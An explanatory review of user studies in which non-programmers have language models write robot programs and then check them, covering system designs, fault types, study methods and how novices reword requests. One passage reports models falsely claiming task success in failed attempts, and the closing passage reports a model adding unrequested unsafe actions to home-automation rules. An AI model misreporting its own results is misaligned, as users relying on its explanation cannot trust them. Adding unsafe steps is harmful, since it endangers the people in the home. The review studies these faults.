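# User studies of non-programmers writing and checking robot programs with language models

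## What does programming a robot through a language model involve?

End-user robot programming lets people who need a robot's work set it up themselves, without an engineer to write the program. They might be a pharmacist who wants capsules moved into bottles, or someone at home who wants a robot to greet visitors. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models, AI systems that produce text or code from a written request, for this purpose. The person describes the task in ordinary words, the model writes a program, and the person decides whether to run it. Researchers have learned a fair amount about whether people like working this way, but less about how well they decide whether to run a program. That decision matters because a bad program can make the robot knock over a beaker or trap a hand.

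Most participants in these studies are novices with little or no experience of programming or robots, though researchers differ on how much experience a novice can have. Some are domain workers, such as biologists or pharmacists, who may never have used a robot but know what a correct preparation looks like.

### Before language models

The teach pendant, a handheld control unit, is a common tool for programming robot arms. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as hard for non-experts because the operator has to specify joint positions and build the task from scratch, one step at a time. Researchers have looked for easier methods, and *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) reviews many of the earlier ones.

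In programming by demonstration, a person moves the robot's arm by hand along the path it should follow. In visual methods, the user arranges items on a screen instead of typing code. *Preparation of Personalized Medicines through Collaborative Robots* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2025) lists flowcharts, trees of steps and puzzle blocks. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) adds trigger-action rules, in which the user pairs an event with a response. Blocks prevent syntax errors because they connect only where the language's grammar allows it. They are still in use, and SocietyByte's *When Workers Program the Robots* (2026) shows a block editor beside a live 3D view of the robot's work cell.

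In *Alchemist*, Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that these methods still leave the logic to the user. The user has to decide, for example, that the gripper opens before it closes, or that a step repeats ten times.

Before ChatGPT, users could already type instructions to a robot through the chat window of CAPIRCI, a system at the University of Brescia. Its software recognised only a finite set of phrases and led the user through a rigid question-and-answer exchange. Bimbatti, Fogli and Gargioni (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Support End-User Development of Robot Programs?*, replaced that software with ChatGPT. Users could then write a single sentence telling the robot to pick up ten flasks, turn each one twice and put them all in a container.

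Earlier the same year, *ChatGPT for Robotics*, by Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues at Microsoft (2023), had described a general method. Engineers write a library of plainly named robot functions and list them in a prompt, together with the goal. The user then reads the code that ChatGPT returns, or watches it run in a simulator, and tells ChatGPT what to fix before the program goes to the robot. The user supervises "on the loop", whereas an engineer used to be in the loop, writing the code. Bimbatti and colleagues identified a weakness in this method, which is that it assumes the user can understand the code well enough to judge it. Much of the later design work is an attempt to avoid relying on that assumption.

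### What the model receives

In a study of Alchemist, a system built by Karli and colleagues, participants did a simplified version of a routine laboratory job, preparing a growth medium, with beads in place of reagents. One life scientist typed an instruction to "pour the water from the 250ml graduated cylinder to the 500ml beaker" and then put the cylinder gently back.

Alchemist uses GPT-4. In a standing instruction, the researchers told the model to act as a robot programming helper, described the robot and its gripper, and listed the beakers and cylinders on the table with their dimensions. They also supplied an example request with the code that answers it. Most important, they gave it the skill library, a fixed set of robot functions that engineers write in advance and the model may call in a program. Alchemist's library has a high-level function, `pour(target_name)`, which needs only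 the name of a container because an engineer has already worked out the movement. It also has a low-level one, `move(x,y,z,roll,pitch,yaw)`, for which the model must supply a position and an orientation as six numbers. The low-level function allows a much wider range of movements, but the model can make many more mistakes when using it.

Alchemist then adds a reminder to use the library before every request and an order to return the arm to its home position after it. Because this request contains the word "pour", Alchemist also adds orders to call the pour function without first moving above the beaker, put the container back where it stood, and open the gripper. Karli and colleagues wrote these additions in response to errors they ran into. The additions specify much of the pouring program before GPT-4 starts writing it. A request to "empty" the cylinder would not trigger the same pouring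 instructions.

All this scaffolding was necessary in 2023. When Bimbatti and colleagues gave ChatGPT loosely specified requests, it returned different answers each time, many of them wrong. Example files alone did not fix this. They got consistent, correct output only after they sent a formal description of the file format and written constraints, and they tried only small, simple tasks.

The designers also decide how much freedom the model has. Alchemist lets it write Python. In *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), the model may only produce a list of function calls in a fixed data format, which software can check against the function library before anything runs. The library starts with five functions and, unusually, grows as the system turns sequences that recur in earlier programs into new functions. PRAISE, the pharmacy system that Gargioni and colleagues built, gives its model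 little freedom. The model fills in the details of three stages (mixing, packaging and storage), and a template written by the developers supplies the rest of the program, so the system is of little use outside the job it was designed for.

### What the person can check

A user's first chance to catch a mistake can come before any program exists. In *Cocobo*, Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024) built a system for a mobile service robot that answers each request with a list of the user's needs as the model has interpreted them. The model writes code only after the user confirms the list. PRAISE likewise ends its chat with a summary of the preparation. Users can catch a misread request at this stage, but they can't tell how the robot will move.

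The systems differ most in the next step, showing the user the program. Alchemist's chat window shows only the model's explanation of its code. The code is in an editor that stays closed until the user opens it, because Karli and colleagues did not want to overwhelm people with panels. A participant who never opens the editor is checking the model's explanation rather than the code. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) puts the code in the chat, with a simulation alongside. Cocobo draws a flowchart, and PRAISE shows one block for each of its three stages. SHRIMP lists the robot's actions as steps, or primitives, that the user can expand. A single "pick and place" contains nine smaller movements, each with settings the user can inspect and change.

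A picture of a program is useful only to the extent that it matches the program. PRAISE uses ordinary parsing software to turn the stored data into blocks, so the blocks match the data. Cocobo uses the language model to derive a flowchart from the code and to write new code when the user edits the flowchart. The flowchart's boxes contain descriptions in ordinary language instead of the actual parameters that a conventional editor would show. These descriptions are easier for a novice, but the additional translation between code and flowchart can introduce more errors.

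Porfirio and colleagues give an example, from a test without users, of an error that a reader could find without knowing code. The command was to find a roommate and tell them about a phone call. In the sample output, the robot walks to the roommate, picks up the phone, points at it and announces "I found my phone!" A program could contain all of those actions and run without errors, but anyone who knew what the command was for would see the problem at once.

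Even a careful reader cannot always tell whether a program is correct. In an omelette program that ChatGPT wrote for Vemprala and colleagues, the robot goes to the pan, calls `pick_up("pan")` and then calls `use_item("pan")`, with a comment that this places the pan on the stove. No line moves the robot to the stove before that step. It goes there only near the end, to turn the stove on. Whether this is a fault depends on what `use_item` does, which the program does not show.

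A trial run on screen shows the user some of this. Some simulations show little more than the robot's planned path. SHRIMP also calculates the physics of the objects, so a user can see whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin falls in or drops off the side, and can replay the plan one step at a time. *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* adds a simulated copy of the robot to a system of chat and blocks for the same purpose. In RoboCritics, automatic checks called critics also examine the simulated movement for hazards such as a collision or excessive speed. The user can press a button to send a critic's warning back to the model for a revised program.

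SkillComposer runs a program in the simulator as soon as the program passes automatic checks, and shows the user the functions and a summary afterwards. This order is harmless with a simulated arm, but with a real one the user would only learn what the program was while the arm was moving, or later.

The last step is to run the program on the physical robot, which can fail in ways that the screen never showed. Alchemist locates objects with printed markers and SHRIMP with a depth camera, so the scene on the screen is only an estimate of the real table where the arm moves. Cocobo has no simulator, so its users test a program by sending it straight to the robot. This seems reasonable for a robot that rolls to a named place and speaks, but it would be a poor way to test an arm holding glassware.

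### A program or a single command

Unlike a single command, such as telling a robot to fetch one cylinder, a program is something the user can keep. CAPIRCI saves each task in a library, where the user can reuse it alone or as part of a larger task, and PRAISE stores preparations in the same way. Alchemist users can either automate a whole procedure or give the robot one command at a time while they work beside it.

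A saved program needs different checking from a single command. The person who gives a command is usually there if it goes wrong, but a saved program repeats its fault on every run, perhaps for a colleague who never saw the original request. Programs can also branch, and a single successful trial tests only one branch. For example, one of Cocobo's five robot functions detects whether a person is standing in front of the robot, so a program can do one thing if somebody is there and another if not.

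### How researchers compare these systems

Some studies observe people using a single system. The studies of Cocobo, PRAISE and Alchemist all did this, and Alchemist's included both life scientists and robotics students. Such studies are good for finding problems, but they cannot show whether another design would have worked better.

Researchers need a baseline, a simpler version of the system to compare against. Schroder and colleagues used a version of SHRIMP that hides the plan, Kim and colleagues used RoboCritics without its critics, and Woods and Seifi used SkillComposer's coding model alone. All three baselines also use language models, so outperforming them doesn't show that a system is better than block-based programming or a teach pendant.

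In a within-subjects design, every participant tries every version. Schroder and colleagues had each person attempt the same task once with each of three versions. This removes differences between people from the comparison, which helps when the sample is small, but people get better with practice and may favour whichever version they used last. Researchers therefore vary the order from person to person, which is called counterbalancing, so that no version always benefits from coming last. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version. Kim and colleagues split 18 people this way, with critics for one group and none for the other. Practice on one version then cannot affect results on the other, but a few unusually able people in one group can skew the comparison.

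Two questionnaires recur in these studies, the System Usability Scale (SUS) and NASA-TLX. For the SUS, participants rate how far they agree with ten statements about a system, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage, and a typical product gets about 68. For NASA-TLX, participants rate how demanding a task felt, with separate ratings for factors such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Higher scores mean a more demanding task. Both questionnaires record opinions, so a participant can give a high SUS score to a system whose program contains a fault they never noticed. Similarly, a low NASA-TLX score may only mean that the participant ran the program without checking it.

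Effect size describes how large a difference is. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average A − average B) / standard deviation

If one system averages 70 on the SUS and another 60, and scores typically spread 20 points around the average, then the effect size d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide less than one time in twenty. With a dozen participants, a medium effect can easily fail that test.

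The table lists the main studies. *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) serves only as a comparison because participants assemble the program by hand, while the language model helps with a story, goals and hints.

| System and study | Year | Participants | Robot | Model | Program shown as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemist, Karli and colleagues | 2024 | 5 life scientists, 5 robotics students | Physical robot with gripper | GPT-4 | Explanation in chat; Python code in an editor |
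| Cocobo, Ge and colleagues | 2024 | 16 novices | Temi service robot | GPT-4 | Flowchart and text explanation |
| PRAISE, Gargioni and colleagues | 2025 | 9 people in pharmacy and related fields | Robot steps simulated | gpt-3.5-turbo | Summary in chat, then blocks |
| RoboCritics, Kim and colleagues | 2026 | 18 adults | UR3e arm | gpt-4o | Code in chat, with simulation |
| SHRIMP, Schroder and colleagues | 2026 | 35 adults | Two Franka arms | GPT-5.1 | Editable list of steps, with simulation |
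| SkillComposer, Woods and Seifi | 2026 | 12 novices | Simulated robot | Not named | List of function calls and a summary |
| Robo-Blocks (comparison only), Sato and colleagues | 2026 | 14 novices | Misty II social robot | gpt-4o | Blocks that the participant assembles |

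## What goes wrong in the robot programs that models write?

Chen and Huang (2023), in *Forgetful Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Bard and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the same robot task ten times each, and none of the 30 programs completed it. The task, a common step in biochemical lab work, was to make a robot arm pick up a 25 ml measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a 500 ml beaker and put the cylinder back. No users took part. The researchers wrote the prompt and included a skill library, the glassware sizes and a worked example of a very similar task, so the models had more help than most end users could give them.

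### Errors that stop a program and errors that do not

Chen and Huang sorted the faults by hand into two classes. An interpretation error stops the program from running. For example, the model calls an undefined function, leaves a bracket open, omits an import, or fails to start the connection to the Robot Operating System (ROS), the software that links a robot's parts. An execution error lets the program run but makes the robot do the wrong thing. Some execution errors are factual, in which the model makes up information, and others are physical, in which the actions would fail on a real table.

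Execution errors were far more common. In the trial-by-trial results, 25 of the 30 programs had execution errors and no interpretation errors.

The "forgetting" in the paper's title refers to information in the prompt that the models did not use. The prompt gave the cylinder's height as 15.5 cm and the beaker's as 12 cm, but one program set them to 6.5 cm and 25 cm. The program passes these heights to the motion planner, the software that works out how the arm can move without hitting anything. If the program gives the planner less than half the cylinder's real height, the planner can choose a path that knocks the top of the cylinder against something.

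Another program had the arm pour, move back over the beaker, go down and open its gripper, which would have dropped the cylinder. The program then moved the empty gripper to the cylinder's original place, in a line whose comment described putting the cylinder back. A user who read only the comments would have found every step they had asked for.

Telling the models in the prompt to treat the information as fact did not solve the problem. Two other changes helped. Chen and Huang added a library function that returns a vessel's size, so the model no longer had to copy numbers from the prompt. They also added pouring instructions much like Alchemist's to the request, including one not to move above the beaker first. They then ran another ten trials with each model.

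| Model | Programs that completed the task | Execution errors | Programs with an interpretation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 19, then 1 | 4, then 4 |
| Bard | 0 of 10, then 8 of 10 | 20, then 1 | 0, then 2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0 of 10, then 4 of 10 | 18, then 3 | 1, then 6 |

(The paper's text gives Bard's completion rate as 70%, but its list of trials shows eight successes.)

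The remedies changed the kind of failure as well as the number. Most of the bad programs would have run before, but all 12 that still failed afterwards contained an interpretation error, which would stop the program and is much easier for a user to notice.

The improvement probably overstates how much the remedies would help on other tasks, because Chen and Huang tested them on the same task that had revealed the errors. The remedies also depend on knowing what went wrong, and an end user would have no reason to forbid the extra movement until they had seen it. End users also can't add a function to the library.

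### Newer models

Newer models fail less often. In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and newer models, with 50 simulated attempts at each combination of model, task and wording. When told only to throw away some rubbish, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 24% of attempts, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in 70%. Most of GPT-3.5's failures were programs that could not run because the model had mixed explanations or forbidden import lines into the code. The stronger models made that mistake less often, and a larger share of their failures came from programs that ran but, for example, opened the gripper before the arm reached the bin or reached for an object too far away.

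More detailed requests helped with some of these faults. Across all eight models, average success on the rubbish task rose from 50% to 69% when the instruction also gave the task's purpose and the limits of the robot's reach. Success at opening a wine bottle rose only from 14% to 27%. In that task, the arm usually reached the bottle with its gripper at the wrong angle, which the extra detail did not address.

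In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o's programs on a real household robot. Without checks, the programs completed 6 of 15 tasks, and returning Python's error messages to the model raised this only to 7. Their own system, which uses a simpler command language and checks each movement against the robot's current map, completed 14. The test does not show how much the language and the checking each contributed. They counted a task as successful if the program ran without a program error or a runtime failure such as a collision, so a program could count as successful without doing what the user wanted.

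GPT-4o is now an old model. In *CodeActionBench*, a test of 25 simulated tasks, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and the weakest of nine configurations in 2.7%. The models had to find the objects in camera images and could revise their programs as they went. Results can be much better when a model has privileged access to the simulation. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports success from 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting positions, though on only two tasks with a gift box.

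The systems in the user studies fall between these two tests, because printed markers or a depth camera supply the positions of objects and engineers supply the library. *CaP-X* (2026) warns that high-level functions designed by people make it hard to separate a model's ability from the help the functions give it. A current model with Chen and Huang's markers and library would probably do far better than the models of 2023. Repeating their 30 trials would test this with little effort.

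Newer models still write programs that run but do the wrong thing. In *ROSTrans*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to convert existing robot software from ROS 1 to ROS 2. This is engineering work that involves no end user or moving robot, so it serves only as a comparison. Of 3,237 attempts, 7.8% passed. About 46% failed to build or stopped on a missing package or a syntax error, and another 32% started but behaved wrongly when tested. In one case, the original program fetched a list of albums and then requested the titles on each one. The converted program used valid ROS 2 functions but made only one request.

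### One program with four faults

The made-up program below uses functions from Chen and Huang's library to do their pouring task. It omits the earlier lines that start the robot software and register the beaker with the motion planner.

```python
1  x, y, z, roll, pitch, yaw = lib.get_marker_location(15)  # find the cylinder
2  lib.add_cylinder_to_workspace("cylinder", x, y, z + 0.08, 15.5, 2.5)
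3  lib.go(x, y, z + 0.08, roll, pitch, yaw)   # reach for the cylinder
4  lib.close_gripper("cylinder", 0.05)        # grasp it
5  lib.lift_object(0.1)                       # lift it off the table
6  lib.pour("beaker 500mL")                   # pour into the beaker
7  lib.open_gripper()                         # put the cylinder back
8  lib.move_to_home_position()                # go home
```

The program has four faults:

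- The library has no function called `lift_object`.
- Nothing between lines 6 and 7 takes the cylinder back to its place, so the gripper opens near the beaker.
- Line 2 gives the cylinder's height and radius in centimetres, but the function expects metres.
- A flask stands between the cylinder and the beaker. No line registers it with the planner, and the arm's path clips it.

The table treats each fault as if it were the only one.

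| Fault | In the code | In a list of steps | In an on-screen run | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that does not exist | Only if the reader knows the library | No; "lift the cylinder" looks sensible | Yes; the run stops with an error | Yes; the arm stops while holding the cylinder |
| Missing return step | Yes, if the reader notices the gap | Yes, if the list matches the code | Yes, if the screen shows the cylinder as well as the arm | Yes; the cylinder drops |
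| Centimetres for metres | Only if the reader knows the function's units | Only if the list shows sizes with units | Yes; the cylinder is gigantic or the planner finds no path | Yes; the arm probably does not move |
| Path that clips the flask | No | No | Only if the simulated scene includes the flask | Yes |

The missing function is an interpretation error, but the program would run until line 5, when the arm is already holding the cylinder, because Python looks for a function only when it reaches the line that calls it. Software can catch the error before the robot moves by comparing every call with the library, as SkillComposer does. Small models still make such mistakes. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists a call that gave a picking function an `approach_distance` setting it did not accept, and code that referred to a drawer that did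 not exist in the scene.

A list of steps is the best place to spot that the program never puts the cylinder back, provided ordinary software makes the list from the code. If a language model writes the list, it may copy "put the cylinder back" from the comment on line 7, and the list will look complete.

The unit fault could fool a careful user, because 15.5 and 2.5 are the cylinder's correct measurements and will match the glassware when checked. Here the error is too large to do much harm, since the planner receives a cylinder as tall as a five-storey building. A smaller error of the same kind can be worse. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot competition, describes a human-made bug in which a software update changed the units for the arm's joints. The two versions looked almost identical on screen, but the mismatch skewed each joint by roughly 10%.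 The author found the bug two days before the deadline.

Generated code can contain small mistakes. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a model's program for stacking cubes had a wrong plus or minus sign in the formula that converts points in a camera image into positions. The program ran, but it placed the cubes imprecisely.

The flask doesn't make any line of the pouring program wrong, so a person could see the problem at the bench but not by reading the code. Even an automatic critic that examines the arm's path would miss it unless its model of the scene included the flask.

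### Why a running program hides its faults

When a program crashes, the user knows that something is wrong and usually gets an error message with a line number, which they can paste back to the model. When a program runs to the end but does the wrong thing, there is no error message. The user has to know what the right result looks like, notice that this one is different, and work back to the cause. If the cylinder hits something on its way to the beaker, the cause may be a height that the program set several lines earlier. The fault may also appear only some of the time, for example when somebody has left a flask on the bench.

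Users can't safely rely on a model to tell them whether the task succeeded. Lyu and colleagues required each model to state whether it had completed the task, and compared the answer with a hidden check. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 of its 20. This is especially a problem for end users who can't read code and rely on the model's explanation.

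Some faults are visible only to people who know the work. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) took 11 programs for a laboratory pipetting robot from the manufacturer's tutorials and program library to serve as correct examples, and found that two of them reused a pipette tip where they should have taken a fresh one. A program like this can pass the manufacturer's simulator and run without an error while contaminating the samples. A robotics engineer could miss the mistake even while watching every movement, but a biologist has a fair chance of catching it from a list of steps.

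### The faults people make themselves

People also write faulty robot programs without a language model. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 409 people, about a third of whom had some programming experience, program a simulated household robot by joining blocks on a screen. Each person used one of four methods on three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to someone who might be in any room. The study involved no language model, so it serves only as a comparison here.

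People got 72% of their programs right when they arranged the robot's actions in order, the method closest to the programs in this section, and 68% when they wrote trigger-action rules. In the other two methods, people stated goals and the robot learned how to reach them. Success was 60% when people gave only the goals and 51% when they also had to list the relevant actions and conditions.

The study's *Supplementary Material* categorizes the mistakes of the 147 people who submitted at least one wrong program. Among people who put actions in order, the most common mistake was failing to allow for different situations, made by 13 people. For example, when either mail or coffee might arrive on the porch, some participants wrote a program that handled only one of them. Ten people left out a loop that the task needed, and eight gave a loop the wrong condition. Among people who wrote rules, 13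 wrote conflicting ones that called for two different actions in response to the same event.

The blocks prevented most of the interpretation errors that Chen and Huang found. Most of the remaining faults were in programs that could run, some of which would work from one starting position and fail from another. For tasks with random elements, Ayalew and colleagues therefore ran each program five times from different starting positions and counted it as correct only if it worked every time.

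Participants could watch their programs run before submitting them. Those who put actions in order rated their confidence at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but more than a quarter of their programs were wrong. A language model does not necessarily remove this kind of fault, because someone who forgets that the coffee might not arrive can leave that case out of a written request as easily as out of a set of blocks.

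## How do novices ask for a program and repair a bad one?

Novices tend to ask for the result they want, and split the task into single movements only when that request fails. Woods and Seifi saw this when 12 novices used SkillComposer to direct a simulated care robot. One participant typed "I want you to swap the positions of the knife and the spoon." The weaker of the two versions tested often needed a separate request for each object or action.

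### Two versions of SkillComposer

Each participant used both versions through the same screen, in counterbalanced order. In the plain version, a language model wrote a program and the simulator ran it. In the full version, a second model compared the program with the request before the simulator ran it, and returned criticism if it found a problem. If the program failed this review or the software's check of its function calls, the first model revised it, for up to five rounds. Only the full version learned new functions, such as `place_object_on_plate`, from earlier programs.

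Participants practised by moving a banana 25 cm to the right. They then did three tasks with each version: rearranging objects on a table, preparing a meal and feeding the simulated care recipient. They wrote requests in their own words and could send as many as they liked.

| Task | Version | Success rate | Average requests | Average time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | Plain | 0.50 | 5.8 | 6:09 |
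| Rearrange objects | Full | 0.92 | 1.9 | 3:20 |
| Prepare a meal | Plain | 0.92 | 8.2 | 6:10 |
| Prepare a meal | Full | 0.92 | 3.2 | 3:59 |
| Feed the care recipient | Plain | 0.75 | 6.6 | 3:48 |
| Feed the care recipient | Full | 0.67 | 3.5 | 4:16 |

The full version helped most clearly with rearranging objects, a task that 11 people completed with it and 6 with the plain version. Participants were still learning how to word their requests then. With the plain version, they gradually switched to step-by-step commands. In the meal task they sent more requests, and 11 of them succeeded. Some of that improvement may be because the meal task was easier.

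One participant said of the plain version, "I have to kind of program a little bit." Karli and colleagues had objected that older programming tools left the logic to the user, and the plain version largely did too, except that the user typed sentences. Schroder and colleagues identified three prompting strategies among SHRIMP's users.

Eight people completed the feeding task with the full version and nine with the plain one, a difference too small to show that the full version is worse at feeding. Still, Woods and Seifi have a plausible explanation: feeding often needed small corrections near the end, so a quick response mattered more than a good plan. Dividing the average time by the average number of requests gives about 35 seconds per request with the plain version and 73 with the full one.

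The full version averaged 72.1 on the SUS and the plain version 61.4. The effect size was 0.46, close to medium, but individual scores varied widely and the difference was not statistically significant. The two versions also did not differ significantly in participants' ratings of how well the system understood commands, how predictable it was, how well the robot's skills suited the task, or how satisfied they were. In interviews, though, 11 of the 12 participants preferred the full version, often because it could handle a request with several steps.

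### Why the plain version needed single steps

Woods and Seifi also tested the system without participants. They wrote 40 requests and ran each one five times. The plain version succeeded every time at simple commands, such as grabbing a yellow fruit. It succeeded in 32% of attempts at requests with several steps, such as picking up a sphere, moving it 50 cm and releasing it. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at feeding requests with several steps, such as giving the person a peach and then a banana.

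Program length helps to explain these failures. For feeding requests with several steps, the plain version's programs averaged 1.5 function calls. Adding only the reviewing model raised the average to 10.4 calls and success to 98%. The plain version was apparently stopping after a step or two, so participants who sent one step at a time had found the right remedy. Stopping so early also makes the plain version a rather weak baseline, since even the faulty pouring programs that Chen and Huang collected in 2023 contained a whole sequence of actions.

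Nearly all of the improvement came from the reviewing model. The learned functions shortened the programs, but without the reviewer they barely changed the success rate. In requests that depended on position, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, the functions may have lowered the success rate, which was 76% with the reviewer alone and 40% with both, though results varied a lot between runs. Participants never tried the reviewer alone, so the user study did not test whether they would have done better without the learned functions.

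The full version succeeded in every attempt at the multi-step feeding requests that the researchers wrote, but a third of participants failed to complete the feeding task with it. The two figures measure different things, because participants had to complete the whole task, including the last few centimetres, in their own words. Still, the gap is a good reason not to predict novices' success from researchers' requests.

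The reviewing model also takes over part of the user's job, checking whether the program does what was requested, but it can only compare the program with the words it receives. If someone asks for the wrong bowl, or forgets to mention that the spoon must stay level, a program can match the request and still be wrong.

### Wording requests to physical robots

In *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla et al., 2024), eleven able-bodied adults aged 72 to 91 used spoken commands to control Obi, a commercial feeding robot with a spoon and four bowls. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each command into Python code, which the robot ran immediately. Participants had up to three attempts at each of five set tasks, and after each attempt they said whether the robot had done the task adequately.

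Nearly all of the 11 participants eventually got the robot to do what they asked. All 11 got a scoop from one bowl and then a scoop from another, and 10 got three scoops from the same bowl. Tasks that involved a matter of degree, such as speed or size, were harder, and two people failed to get a quick scoop or a large scoop in three attempts. The robot could not sense how much food was in a bowl, so even a correct program could produce a small scoop. Rewording the command could not fix that, and participants could not tell whether a small scoop came from a bad program or a nearly empty bowl.

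Padmanabha and colleagues had already found a problem with "faster" at an earlier public demonstration. The model could choose any speed from 0 to 80 degrees per second, and when someone asked for "a little faster" it sometimes added 5 and sometimes 20. People often missed the small increases, and the large ones confused them. The researchers replaced the range with a scale from 0 to 5. They also rewrote the model's instructions several times and merged the function for scraping a bowl with the one for scooping from it, because the model kept scraping and then bringing an empty spoon to the user's mouth. The older adults could not make repairs like these because they could only repeat a command or reword it.

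During a free meal afterwards, five people asked the robot to mix foods, although the library had no function for mixing. For two of them, the model had the robot scoop from one bowl and then another before moving to the mouth, giving them a mixed bite. One of the others concluded that the robot "didn't seem to know what mix meant." Someone who doesn't know which functions exist can't easily tell whether to rephrase the request or give up.

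Vemprala and colleagues recommended that a person inspect the code before it runs. Padmanabha and colleagues considered this impractical for an assistive robot that has to respond immediately, so they limited the model to movements they had programmed in advance. Participants therefore checked the model's work only by watching the robot. People easily notice when they get the wrong food, and noticing late does little harm when a light arm is carrying yogurt along a safe path.

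People also seem to prefer speaking freely. In *Structured and Unstructured Speech2Action Frameworks for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kodur, Zand and colleagues, 2023), 30 adults commanded a robot both by reading from an exact script and by talking as they would in conversation, and they preferred conversation. *Examining Diverse Gender Dynamics in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zand, Kodur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants sat at a table in a mock kitchen and asked the robot to fetch ingredients such as pasta or garlic. They made requests for the robot to carry out immediately and did not inspect or save a program.

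We can't tell from the preference which method led to fewer mistakes. Mistakes could come from the speech recognition, the language models (BERT and GPT-Neo, both small by current standards) or the robot itself. Kodur and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the robot's failures lowered people's opinion of it. With 30 participants, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result is another reason not to take a favourable rating as evidence that the robot did the job correctly.

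Instructions are harder for a model to interpret when people speak freely. Kyrarini's slides, *Interactive Assistive Robots for Persons with Impairments* (2023), describe an earlier cooking study with 25 people. Participants started formally, then became more conversational and used more fragments. Some made up names, such as "the other bowl", and some forgot the order of the steps and had to go back. A system that accepts only complete instructions in the right order would handle such speech badly.

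A person may also want to correct the robot while it is moving. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, study how language models interpret these interruptions. A word such as "left" could change the current movement or refer to the next one, so the model needs information about what the robot is doing as well as the person's words.

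### Where beginning programmers get stuck

The robot studies are too small to show much about how often rewording works. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study without a robot, gives more detail. Its participants were 120 students at three US institutions who had each completed one introductory programming course. Each student tried to get OpenAI's Codex model to solve eight small problems like those in that course.

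The researchers presented each problem through examples of inputs and correct outputs, because students might have copied a description written in words. For example, given the list [1, 2, 3] and the number 1, a function should return [1, 2, 3], and given [2, 2, 2] and 3, it should return [8, 8, 8]. The student had to work out that the function raises each number to a power and then explain this to Codex. A website ran the resulting code against the examples and displayed any failures. The student could then edit their description or move on.

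Students eventually solved 57% of the problems, but only 24% of their attempts succeeded. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt at a problem, and another gave up after 26. Students who got a problem last did no better than those who got it first, so about an hour of practice made no detectable difference. But the 12 people using SkillComposer's plain version seemed to improve within a session, perhaps because sending one step at a time was an easy fix to discover.

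Many students said that they understood a problem but could not describe it well enough to get a working program. Some left out a necessary detail, such as a capital letter in the output. Students who had programmed outside the introductory course wrote better descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues estimated each description's chance of success by running it repeatedly through another model, StarCoder. The average was 24% for these students and 17% for the rest.

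The automatic tests spared students most of the work of judging whether code was correct, but students still made mistakes. When they finished with a problem, the website asked them whether the code was correct. They said yes about 590 times, and in about 50 of those cases the code had failed a test. Some also had trouble understanding code that used unfamiliar parts of Python. Robot users can instead judge a program by watching the robot, and novices using Alchemist tended to avoid the code altogether.

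When a description failed, students usually added detail. On problems that they solved after more than one attempt, the final description was on average nine words longer than the first. Few students removed anything or started again, even when starting again would have been better. Many thought that the model looked up keywords in something like a dictionary, so they tried to find the right technical terms.

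The model's behaviour made it hard to learn from a failure. Students sometimes submitted the same description twice and got two different programs. One asked, "But if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" More than half of the students also edited a description and got the same wrong program back. This happened in 70 of the 340 cases in which a student gave up on a problem. Either experience could reasonably lead a student to the wrong conclusion about whether an edit had helped.

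Codex dates from 2021, and a current model would solve far more of these problems from the same descriptions. The students also had to work out the task from examples, whereas someone who wants a robot to fill a beaker already knows what they want. But the students had all passed a programming course and had software that flagged wrong code, and a novice with a robot usually has neither advantage. The 57% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often robot users succeed, but the students' difficulties with rewording probably carry over wherever a model's response to the same words varies.

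### When the model fills in what the user left out

When a request is short, the model has to fill in the missing details. *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?* (Andrao, Morra and Schiavo, 2026) examined how this affects home automation, again without a robot. The researchers showed eight videos of automated homes to 14 people with intellectual disabilities and asked them for instructions that would produce what each video showed. They classified 56 of the 127 instructions as rules and gave those 56 to ChatGPT-4o, along with a list of the home's devices and a simple floor plan. They asked it for pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program, without comments.

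Two researchers judged that 19 of the 56 outlines (about 34%) had practical errors. Six had safety implications. One participant had asked for a warning if the house was on fire. The model added the warning, but also unlocked the doors, opened the windows and turned on the ceiling lights, which could help a fire spread. Another rule was about waiting while someone was in the bathroom. In the video, a red light came on when somebody tried the door handle, but the rule did not mention the light, and the model wrote code that could lock a person inside.

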